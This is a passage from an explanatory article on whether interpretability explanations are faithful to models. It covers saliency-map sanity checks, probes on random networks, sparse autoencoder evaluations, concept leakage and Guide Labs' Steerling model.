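3. The language model named the remaining clusters, and repeated merging of near-duplicates reduced them to about 33,000 concepts.
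4. The researchers trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and used it to label 11 billion passages, or about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The last step probably took little computation compared with training. The labelling model has about 0.6 billion parameters, and a model needs roughly two operations per parameter to read one token. Labelling the whole collection would therefore take about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or a little over 2% of the computation used to train Steerling. The study's budgets don't include this work.

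The labels are also imperfect. Another language model rated the relevance of the labelling model's choices on passages it had not been trained on, and the average score was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means a concept is only weakly present. Labels alone did not make Steerling easy to control either. After the main training run, it often failed to respond when researchers strengthened a less common concept, so Guide Labs had to add four short phases of training on text with a separate set of labels for individual tokens.

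A developer also has to decide before training begins which concepts to label. Guide Labs drew most of its concepts from the training text, and 38% of them fall under science. Only eight of the labels concern AI alignment. A company that wanted to distinguish several kinds of deception would probably have to define them, relabel the text and retrain the model.

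## Whether the explanation is true of the model

Interpretability is worth pursuing only if the explanations describe the model correctly. An explanation can convince people without being faithful to the model. Researchers test whether an explanation is convincing by asking people if it seems clear and plausible, but to test whether it is faithful, they have to compare it with what the model does.

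### Checking an explanation against the model

The most direct test of an explanation is to change the input or something inside the model and compare the result with what the explanation predicted. The lender's network predicts 60 days for the applicant with six missed payments, a new job and debts at 20% of income. LIME's local formula attributes four days to each missed payment, so removing all six should lower the prediction to 36 days. The network instead predicts 20, because h₂ becomes active again. The formula sounds reasonable and is correct for small changes, but here it is wrong by 16 days. Anthropic's spider experiment ran the same kind of test inside a network. Swapping in the ant direction should have changed the answer from 8 to 6, and it did.

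Researchers can also repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights. That network has learned nothing, so if a method finds an equally good explanation there, its success on the trained network is weak evidence of what training produced.

Another test is to apply the explanation to inputs that weren't used to produce it. The explanation of the bracket-counting circuit passed by predicting errors on long lists, but many of Drori's pruned circuits failed on new sentences.

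### Saliency maps and the 2018 sanity checks

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that mattered most to a prediction, usually as bright areas on a photograph. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the output with respect to each part of the input. For the lender's applicant with two missed payments, these gradients are 8 for missed payments, −2 for years in the job and 0.5 for debt.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that a saliency map is useful for debugging a model only if it depends on the model's weights. They replaced the weights with random ones, both throughout the network and in one layer at a time, and compared the new maps with the originals. Suppose the lender explained each prediction by highlighting the largest number on the application form. For this applicant, the lender would highlight the debt, at 30% of income. The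 highlight would stay the same whatever the network's weights were, so this method would fail the test even though its output might look like an explanation.

The technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues tested two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, and found that their maps depended on neither the model's weights nor its training data. To test dependence on the data, they trained a model on the same images with shuffled labels, which should have changed the maps considerably. The problem is easy to miss by eye because, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out, an edge detector can produce a coherent outline of an object without any connection to the model's decision.

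A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that the result of the random-weights check depends on the images. Researchers trained models to label only one object, such as a digit or a shape, in pictures that contained several, so they knew which object the map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed the check on these tasks. Failing the original check therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless everywhere.

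Researchers still test explanation maps by checking whether they change when the model's weights are random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* reports that the maps of its own image model changed greatly in this test. Such a change shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map can still misdescribe what they do.

### Probes on untrained networks

Researchers have since tested other tools on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

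Méloux and colleagues trained probes on a language model and on 100 copies with random weights. They then calculated:

p = (1 + number of random networks that did at least as well) / 101

If nine random networks matched the trained one, p would be about 0.10, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard of 0.05. The researchers ran three experiments:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on BERT, an older language model, judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the random networks.
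- **Parts of speech.** Probes identified nouns, verbs and other word classes. Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than random networks.
- **Geography.** Probes on a small Pythia model estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial vectors for the tokens already allowed an R² of about 0.45. Passing these vectors through random layers reduced it to about 0.38, while the trained layers improved it slightly and ended clearly ahead.

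A probe can do well on a random network because the network still passes on much of its input. A review that contains "awful" produces different activations from one that contains "superb", and the probe itself can learn the difference. BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment or grammar, but a probe's accuracy has to be compared with a stronger baseline than guessing to show what the layers learned.

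Even a probe that easily beats random networks shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Amnesic probing tests for use by erasing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, the earlier probe read years in the job from the sum of the lender's two neurons. If researchers shifted both neurons by equal amounts so that the sum was always the same, the lender's predictions would not change, so the network evidently doesn't use the sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that between 2016 and 2019 researchers built up a rich catalogue of information that probes could find in models, but cautions that they still need to consider what such findings justify.

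### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, and researchers often report the quality of the reconstruction as explained variance. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than always predicting the average activation. A good score doesn't show that the autoencoder found the features the model uses.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered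 43%.

The autoencoders found almost only the most common features, but an auditor might care most about a rare one, such as a feature that is active only when a model plans to deceive someone. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real networks, but Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make features harder to recover.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-2B with deliberately handicapped ones. In the main comparison, each feature started with a random direction and had to stay within about 37 degrees of it. The summary scores were:

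| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy in predicting, from a feature's description, when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of single features in detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most surprising because it comes from interventions on the model. A typical edit would make the model place Paris in Japan while still predicting that Parisians speak French. Edits using the handicapped features worked as well as edits using the trained ones, so a successful edit doesn't prove that a feature is one of the model's own.

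However, the handicapped directions were not entirely random. A direction 37 degrees from its starting point can have 60% of its length along something learned in training, and the rest of the autoencoder trained normally. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. The study is therefore strong evidence that the usual scores are weak tests, but much weaker evidence that trained features are arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present it as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

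### When two explanations fit equally well

Several explanations can also fit the results of the same interventions. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example, which could describe a lender's network that refuses a loan if either of two neurons, A and B, is active. Both neurons copy the same warning sign, so the network makes the same decisions if a researcher deletes just one of them. "A makes the decision" and "B makes the decision" both fit perfectly, and neither is simpler.

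Two further interventions rule out every explanation except the one that includes both neurons. If the researcher switches on B for an applicant without the warning sign, the network refuses the loan, but the explanation that mentions only A predicts approval. Switching on A instead rules out the explanation that mentions only B in the same way. In a large network, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every explanation that fits instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

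### Concept leakage

Built-in methods pass some of these tests automatically. In a strict concept bottleneck, the prediction depends only on the concept scores, so the model must use them. But a score may contain information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem called concept leakage (Mahinpei et al., 2021).

Suppose the lender predicts late payment from one concept, "stable job", and reads any score above 0.5 as a yes. The final step is:

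days late = 295 − 500 × score

Two borrowers both have stable jobs. The network scores this concept 0.51 for the one who will pay late and 0.59 for the one who will pay on time, and it follows the same pattern throughout the records. It predicts that the first will pay 40 days late and the second zero days late. Anyone who checks the concept will find it correct for both borrowers, yet the difference between the predictions comes entirely from the 0.08 difference between the scores.

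An intervention wouldn't expose the problem. Raising the first score to 0.59 lowers the prediction by 40 days, which matches the formula exactly. The formula is true of the model, but the label is misleading because job stability is not what distinguishes the two borrowers.

Training can produce this result when it adjusts the concept scores and the final step together. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the loss on a correct "yes" is 0.67 at a score of 0.51 and 0.53 at 0.59. These losses are small compared with the benefit of predicting late payment perfectly. The lender could check for leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1. Both borrowers would then get the same prediction, and a sharp drop in accuracy would show that the decimals had carried hidden information. A developer can also train the final step on the true concept labels instead of the network's scores, so that training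 no longer rewards leakage.

A side channel around the bottleneck may carry a second copy of a named concept, so editing the concept in the bottleneck would leave that copy in place. CB-LLM, a language model in Gao and colleagues' survey, uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from its side channel.

### Clearer neurons and hidden features

Making some parts of a network easier to read may make the rest harder to read. Anthropic met this difficulty in 2022, when it replaced the usual activation function in its language models with a softmax linear unit:

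output = input × softmax(input)

The softmax gives each neuron a share of the layer's total activity, so a larger share for one neuron leaves less for the others. With three neurons, the inputs (3, 0, 0) become about (2.7, 0, 0). The inputs (1.73, 1.73, 1.73) have about the same length as a vector, but become about (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). A feature concentrated in one neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while one spread over several loses most of it. This creates pressure during training for features to have their own neurons.

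People who examined neurons without knowing which model they came from found a clear meaning more often in the new models. But the change by itself made the models perform worse, so Anthropic added a normalisation step that restored performance. Normalisation rescales activations, so it can amplify the small values that the softmax has almost removed. The models may therefore have kept some features in a faint, spread-out form that was harder to find than before, and a count of readable neurons would show the improvement but not these hidden features.

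### What Steerling's conditions guarantee

Guide Labs tries to specify in advance what a faithful explanation requires. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which Adebayo co-wrote, sets five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | What supports it in Steerling |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The explained parts belong to the computation of the output | The design of the concept module |
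| Agreement | The predicted effect of a change matches the measured effect, within a set tolerance | A linear final step |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the changes used in the test | Training on masked text and limits on concept edits |
| Interpretation | The human description matches what the part encodes | Concept labels and human ratings |
| Coverage | The explained parts account for at least a set share of the prediction | Measurement |

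Concept leakage violates the interpretation condition, but nativeness, agreement and validity can still hold. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender.

Agreement is exact in Steerling's final step because each token's score is a sum. In the earlier example, named concepts added 5, unnamed concepts subtracted 4 and the residual added 1, for a score of 2. If a developer cuts the named concepts' contribution to 3 and holds everything else fixed, the score falls to 0.

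The residual has to stay fixed for this to work. Guide Labs defines it as whatever the concepts leave over, so if the module recalculated it after the edit, it would rise to 3 and the score would return to 2. This definition also means that the parts would add up exactly even if every concept had a random direction, so the exact sum isn't evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Training has to make them meaningful, by comparing the concept scores with labels and by randomly dropping the residual so that the model can't depend on it entirely.

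The guarantee also covers only the final step. Steerling calculates its concept scores from activations produced by an ordinary transformer, and the sum doesn't explain why a concept was active. When Guide Labs steers the model, it adds a concept's direction in earlier layers as well. The effect then passes through transformer layers, so the sum no longer predicts it exactly. Guide Labs acknowledges that its conditions don't make the whole model understandable.

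Training on masked text helps make the explanation valid, because an ordinary model that had never seen a mask might respond to one unpredictably. But Steerling measures a word's importance by averaging gradients at several points between the mask and the word, and most of these points are blends of the two. Guide Labs says the model trained on the states along this path, although training used only masks and whole words, so the guarantee is clearest at the two ends.

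Steerling can also show users training passages that resemble an answer. Guide Labs says this doesn't show that the passages caused the answer. It also says the similarity should come from Steerling's own representations, but a different model encoded the stored passages, and a small trained network translates between the two.

### What passes outside the named concepts

Steerling's concept contribution was 0.876 before instruction training, so the residual supplied the other 12.4% of the total size of the contributions to token scores. The share from outside the named concepts was at least that large, because the measure also counts unnamed concepts. Steerling has three unnamed concepts for every named one, trained to reproduce whatever the named concepts miss. The concept contribution would be 100% even if named concepts supplied only 10% of the total and unnamed ones supplied the rest.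 Developers would still have to work out what the unnamed concepts meant after training, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

The named concepts can only be as accurate as their labels. Each label marks a concept as present somewhere in a passage of roughly 150 tokens, but not where. Steerling combines its token scores into a probability that the concept occurs at least once in the passage. If all 150 tokens scored 0.01, that probability would be about 78% (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰), even though no token clearly expressed the concept. Guide Labs sensibly reports concept contributions for whole passages.

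Guide Labs' human study supports many of the names. Annotators rated how well each name matched a list of words associated with its concept. Names of similar concepts scored 2.72 out of 5, well below the model's own names. Annotators also judged 17% of the word lists incoherent and another 27% borderline. But the ratings covered only words and names, so they didn't test whether Steerling's concept scores carried information beyond the named concepts. To limit this leakage, Guide Labs replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones throughout early training, then does so less often, so leakage could still occur later.

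The mathematics guarantees that the contributions add up, and that changing one concept's score while holding the rest fixed changes each token's score by the calculated amount. Both would still be true if someone shuffled the concept names, so neither shows that the "sports" score measures only sports. Checking that requires examining the labels and testing what else the score contains.
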